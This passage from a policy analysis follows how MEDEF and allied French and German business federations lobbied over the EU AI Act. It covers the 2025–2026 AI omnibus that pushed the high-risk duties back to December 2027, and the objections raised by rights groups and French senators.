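Legal uncertainty is the stronger half of the argument. The French Senate report *L'entreprise 5.0* (Michallet and Garnier, 2026) found that the EU had produced no harmonised standards for high-risk systems and that many member states still had no working supervisory authority. Companies could not meet the 2026 deadlines in practice, and those that had volunteered to prepare early confirmed that guidance was insufficient. A company that prepared early might have to redo its documentation when the standards arrived. This burden is real, but it results from the EU's failure to finish the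 rules on time, and completing the standards would reduce it just as effectively as a delay.

The two senators also warn that excessive rules could discourage entrepreneurs and slow adoption, but they give much less evidence for this. Academics disagree about how the Act will affect innovation. Niestadt cites some who think unclear transparency duties may hold it back, and others who expect the Act to give companies the legal clarity and public trust they need to innovate with more confidence.

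These costs would fall on a minority of MEDEF's members. Genre and Parpais found that 74% of companies using AI did so mainly in support functions such as sales, administration and accounting, and that most users of generative AI used tools that write text. Such work rarely involves a high-risk system. Only 5.5% named human resources as their main area of use, although others may use AI in hiring as a secondary use. The case for relief is strongest for manufacturers of machines and medical devices, and for software companies that sell to employers, banks or schools.

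### The joint papers of autumn 2025

MEDEF criticised regulation more sharply when it wrote with German industry. On 24 September 2025 it held an event on AI with the BDI, under the patronage of MEPs Stéphanie Yon-Courtin and Andreas Schwab. MEDEF's summary of the debate, *L'intelligence artificielle moteur de la transformation industrielle de l'Europe* (2025), covers computing capacity, training and sovereignty but does not mention the AI Act.

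The paper that accompanied the event, BDI and MEDEF's *Artificial Intelligence as a driver of transformation in the EU* (2025), is more critical. The federations complain that risks and overregulation dominate the European debate, and they call for a lean legal framework. They also want the AI Act implemented uniformly across the EU, and legal certainty where it overlaps with the rules on making medicines. Yet they say the ultimate limit on adoption is people's ability to integrate AI into their work, and they list models, data, computing power and skilled staff as the essential conditions for innovation.

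On 17 November 2025, MEDEF (2025) announced a second joint paper, *Accelerating together towards European technological sovereignty*, this time with both the BDI and the Bundesvereinigung der Deutschen Arbeitgeberverbände (BDA), the confederation of German employers. The federations use "technological sovereignty" to mean Europe's ability to make its own decisions and choose its partners freely, without closing its markets. The paper has six priorities: infrastructure, cybersecurity, AI and cloud services, innovation, the reach of foreign laws, and skills. The full text is on the website of MEDEF's Gard branch.

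The section on AI begins with Europe's dependence on other countries for advanced foundation models, chips and cloud services. The federations want Europe to specialise in applying AI to fields such as manufacturing, health and energy, where its companies already have expertise and data. They ask for more data centres and for "edge AI", which runs on the machine or vehicle itself rather than in a distant data centre. They also want public bodies to become early customers of European data centres, and companies to spread their work over several cloud providers so that they rely less on the large American ones.

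The federations criticise the AI Act by name in this section. They object to "double regulations", particularly for industrial AI and medical devices. Software for reading X-rays, for instance, already needs an inspection under medical device law, and the AI Act adds requirements for the same product. They also call the Act's timelines overly optimistic and a serious problem for regulators and for notified bodies, the organisations that inspect such products before sale.

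Neither complaint appears in MEDEF's February report. MEDEF may have changed its emphasis over the next nine months, or the German federations may have contributed these points. The imprint lists one editor from the BDI and one from MEDEF's Brussels office but does not show who wrote which parts. Since MEDEF signed the text, the complaints count as its position.

The nine proposals at the end are milder than the criticism. Most concern public purchasing, data centres, venture capital, supply chains and education. In the two that deal with digital rules in general, the federations ask the EU institutions to coordinate better because there are too many digital regulations, and call for the political will to both simplify and enforce the rules, arguing that rules deter only when enforcement is credible. They do not ask for the AI Act to be amended or postponed, both of which the Commission proposed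 in the AI omnibus two days after MEDEF's announcement.

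## The effort to simplify and delay the Act in 2025 and 2026

The heads of some large French companies were among the chief executives who had asked for a two-year delay that July, writing in their own names and not through MEDEF. ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*, an article on an AI news site, lists Carrefour, BNP Paribas, Airbus and TotalEnergies among the companies. Their "clock-stop" would have delayed duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Commission refused and kept to the legal deadlines, but in November it proposed a delay itself.

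### What MEDEF and its allies asked for

MEDEF signed three joint texts with German federations between that letter and the Commission's proposal. On 29 August, BDI, BDA and MEDEF (2025) called on French and German leaders to "strongly support the Commission's Omnibus proposals, especially on CSRD and CSDDD". An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. The CSRD and CSDDD are EU laws on companies' sustainability reporting and supply chains. The Commission had not yet proposed an omnibus on AI, so the federations were endorsing its general drive for simplification, not a change to the AI Act.

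In their September paper, addressed mainly to the EU and the two governments, BDI and MEDEF went into more detail. Besides calling for a lean legal framework, they complained about the AI literacy duty, which requires companies to see that their staff understand AI. They objected that it burdens companies without making clear how they should share the responsibility, and that penalties could follow. They wanted the EU to support basic AI training first, so that companies could add their own.

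The November paper on technological sovereignty criticised the Act's timelines without asking for a delay. MEDEF may have asked for one in meetings or in a reply to a Commission consultation, but no such request is publicly known. The explicit demands for delay come from other bodies.

On the day the Commission's proposals came out, BusinessEurope's director general, Markus Beyrer, welcomed the "flexibility" in applying the AI Act and urged Parliament and the Council to strengthen such measures (*Digital Omnibus proposals*, 2025). His statement supported a delay the Commission had already proposed.

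The BDI asked for more in its position paper of 23 February 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It wanted lawmakers to decide on the delay separately from the other changes and to allow 12 more months before two transparency duties applied: marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and disclosing deepfakes and certain AI-written texts.

On 12 March nearly 50 business bodies repeated the call for a separate decision in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). They asked members of Parliament and the Council to request a stand-alone postponement from the Commission. Their model was the sustainability omnibus, for which the Commission had proposed a delay in February 2025 that Parliament approved on 3 April. The BDI and four French federations (Numeum, AFNUM, FIEEC and FIM) signed. MEDEF and BusinessEurope did not, although other general employers' bodies,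 the Swedish and Finnish confederations, did. MEDEF may have disagreed with the request, left it to more specialised federations or not been invited.

### The delegation of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, MEDEF took a delegation to meet EU officials about the digital omnibus, the planned Cloud and AI Development Act, and funding for advanced industry. The digital omnibus consists of two main proposals. The AI omnibus amends the AI Act, and the data omnibus mainly changes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Data Act on data sharing, and the rules on cookies and cyber incident reporting.

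The public account of the delegation is the *Compte-rendu* by AFNUM, a federation of digital manufacturers that took part. It records AFNUM's own requests, most of which concerned the data omnibus. AFNUM wanted a real simplification of the GDPR that would suit AI without creating a separate set of AI requirements within it. It also wanted internet users to face fewer consent requests and companies to be able to refuse to share sensitive data without notifying national authorities of the refusal.

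AFNUM did not mention the AI Act's timetable, and its requests cannot be assumed to match MEDEF's. The two may even have disagreed on sovereignty. AFNUM warned at every meeting that reserving a sector for European suppliers could be disastrous, because digital manufacturing depends on global supply chains. In November, MEDEF, BDI and BDA had asked for public purchasing to support European products, especially in security-critical areas. AFNUM described the officials as attentive but did not name them, and there is no record of what MEDEF told them.

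### From late standards to fixed dates

The European Commission justified a delay by arguing that companies would otherwise have to comply before they had the means to do so. After consulting the public and a panel of small firms, it reported that late standards and missing national authorities could prevent key parts of the Act from working. *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, an industry submission in the German Bundestag's lobbying register, described key standards as unlikely to be ready before December 2026, four months after the duties for hiring, credit and other listed uses were due to start. It called for at least 24 more months.

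At a summit in Berlin, the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, also supported the delay, saying that the Act came with "too many uncertainties", as Euronews (2025) reported on 18 November. By then a leaked draft already contained the new date for listed uses, December 2027, so the joint paper that MEDEF had announced a day earlier can hardly have prompted that date. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* names the United States among the sources of pressure on the Commission. Beyrer answered that charge by attributing the proposals to "legitimate and long-standing demands" from European business owners.

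The Commission published the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025. The proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other compliance tools, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The duties would have started earlier if the standards had come early, and no later than December 2027 for listed uses.

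Under this system, a company could not have known its deadline far in advance. Members of Parliament preferred fixed dates, which make planning easier, but if the standards are delayed again, the duties will start without them. Two parliamentary committees backed the changes on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March, and the negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May.

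Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. This was less than seven weeks before the duties for listed uses would have begun. The text became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

| Rules | Date in the 2024 text | Date after the AI omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
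| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot; disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Besides changing the dates, the adopted text eases the rules in several ways, according to the European Parliament's summary. Machinery with AI now has to meet only the safety rules for machinery, which must provide an equivalent level of protection. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so an AI function that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically bring high-risk duties, provided its failure would not endanger health or safety. Companies have to enter less information in the EU database, and firms slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized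 get some of the same exemptions as smaller ones.

Lawmakers also added a prohibition on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against producing such material.

The Act's earlier bans and the duties for general-purpose AI models stayed in force, and model developers could be fined from August 2026, as planned. The European Parliament's negotiating position gave providers until 2 November 2026 to mark AI-generated content, a much shorter extension than the BDI wanted.

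### A hiring tool under the two timetables

Suppose a logistics firm in Lille uses a French software company's program to rank job applicants. Under the 2024 timetable, the software company, as provider, and the logistics firm, as deployer, would have had to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Both now have until 2 December 2027.

The software company benefits most from the extra 16 months. If the standards are ready in time, it can build its technical file around them. A competitor that had already prepared for August 2026 loses its head start. Applicants also lose out. If the program puts someone at the bottom of the list in the autumn of 2026, the AI Act does not yet require the logistics firm to tell them it used AI, although data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply.

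Some AI Act rules apply to the tool anyway. If it analysed video interviews to infer applicants' emotions, it would fall under a ban in force since February 2025. If it questioned applicants through a chatbot, a rule that has applied since August 2026 would require the software company to make sure they knew they were dealing with a machine.

The delay could affect some tools even after it ends. The Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin, so a later start lets more systems qualify for this exception. A supplier that sells its program in November 2027 and then leaves the design alone could avoid the duties for years, although few software companies leave a product unchanged for that long.

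### What the federations got

The industry bodies behind the March letter also wanted to move the regulated sectors from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists EU product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices, on top of the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU brings the requirements in through the sector's own rules.

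| Request or complaint | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines too optimistic | Medef, BDI and BDA | 16 more months for listed uses, 12 for AI in products |
| Double regulation of industrial AI and medical devices | Medef, BDI and BDA | Overlap removed for machinery; for medical devices, a later date and a promise of Commission guidance |
| Unclear AI literacy duty | BDI and MEDEF | The Commission proposed that it and the member states should promote AI literacy instead |
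| Section A products moved to Section B | DIGITALEUROPE and co-signatories, including the BDI | Comparable relief for machinery only |
| Separate decision on the delay | The BDI; DIGITALEUROPE and co-signatories | Not granted, but the whole text passed before the deadline |

MEDEF's complaints about timing were more successful than its complaints about overlapping rules. The relief for machinery matters to its metalworking members, but a maker of AI software that reads X-rays must still meet two sets of requirements. The BDI had objected to this overlap during the final talks, when its deputy director general, Holger Lösch, argued in a press release that lawmakers too often regulated industrial AI as if it were a consumer application. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that industry still found the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital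 rights groups thought it went too far.

### Objections to the AI changes

In July 2025, before the Commission proposed a delay, more than 50 civil society organisations, including the digital rights group Access Now, warned that postponing or reopening the Act would undermine key accountability mechanisms (Kroet, 2025, *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*). The chief executives who wrote to the Commission that month argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. The standards were late, which supports their case for some delay but does not show that it had to last 16 months.

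Two rapporteurs of the Sénat, the upper house of the French Parliament, published their assessment on 13 May 2026, six days after the political agreement. Catherine Morin-Desailly and Karine Daniel did not reject the delay outright, because they considered a fixed date best for legal certainty, but they saw the need for a delay as a sign of a "relative failure" of EU decision-making. In their summary for the Sénat, they also objected that the Commission had presented the text as essentially technical, although it raised questions of substance, and that negotiators had rushed it, and they criticised the neglect of the environment.

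DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories also disliked the pace, but for the opposite reason. They feared that fast negotiations would produce too little simplification. They proposed settling the delay first, which would have given lawmakers more time for the rest and might have met the senators' objection to haste. It would also have given industry more time to lobby for further exemptions.

In *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus*, a report for the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, Narzul and Lucas (2026) accept that EU digital law has become dense and hard to apply, but ask whether the EU is weakening a framework it built on rights and trust. Business groups see less conflict between simplification and that framework. France Digitale, which represents start-ups, called the AI omnibus generally beneficial to young companies. Numeum argued that the Act should work with established rules for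 sectors such as health and machinery, "not above them".

Numeum's argument is persuasive for a factory robot, because machinery law already requires the manufacturer to make it safe. The argument is much weaker for the hiring tool, because no product safety law covers a program that ranks CVs. The delay therefore makes job applicants wait longer for protection that other sector rules do not provide.

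### Objections to the data omnibus

Renaissance Numérique has deeper concerns about the data omnibus, mainly about the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's proposal, the same information could be personal data for one company and not for another, depending on whether each could identify the people concerned. A shop that holds the key to a list of coded customer numbers would have to follow the GDPR, while an analytics firm without the key might not. The think tank considers the Commission's reading of recent case law questionable, and expects the change to create major legal uncertainty and possibly narrow the GDPR's reach. It is more open to the changes on cookies, data sharing and incident reporting, which it thinks could make the law more coherent but need careful examination.

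Morin-Desailly and Daniel also warned of weaker GDPR protection, but regarded the changes for non-sensitive data as mostly technical.

MEDEF has taken a position on data protection but not on this definition. In the November paper, the French and German federations blamed fragmented regulation, "particularly in data protection", for legal uncertainty that holds back start-ups and smaller firms. DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories asked for the GDPR and the AI Act to fit together better, especially on how companies may use data to develop AI. Both sides therefore appeal to legal certainty. If the main problem is that national authorities apply the GDPR differently, closer coordination between them would address it more directly than a new definition, which courts would need years to interpret.

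On 19 November 2026, a year after the Commission's proposal, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights association, joined a broad coalition in a new appeal to EU lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights in the name of simplification. The AI omnibus was already law by then, and the LDH published the appeal under the heading of personal data, as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).
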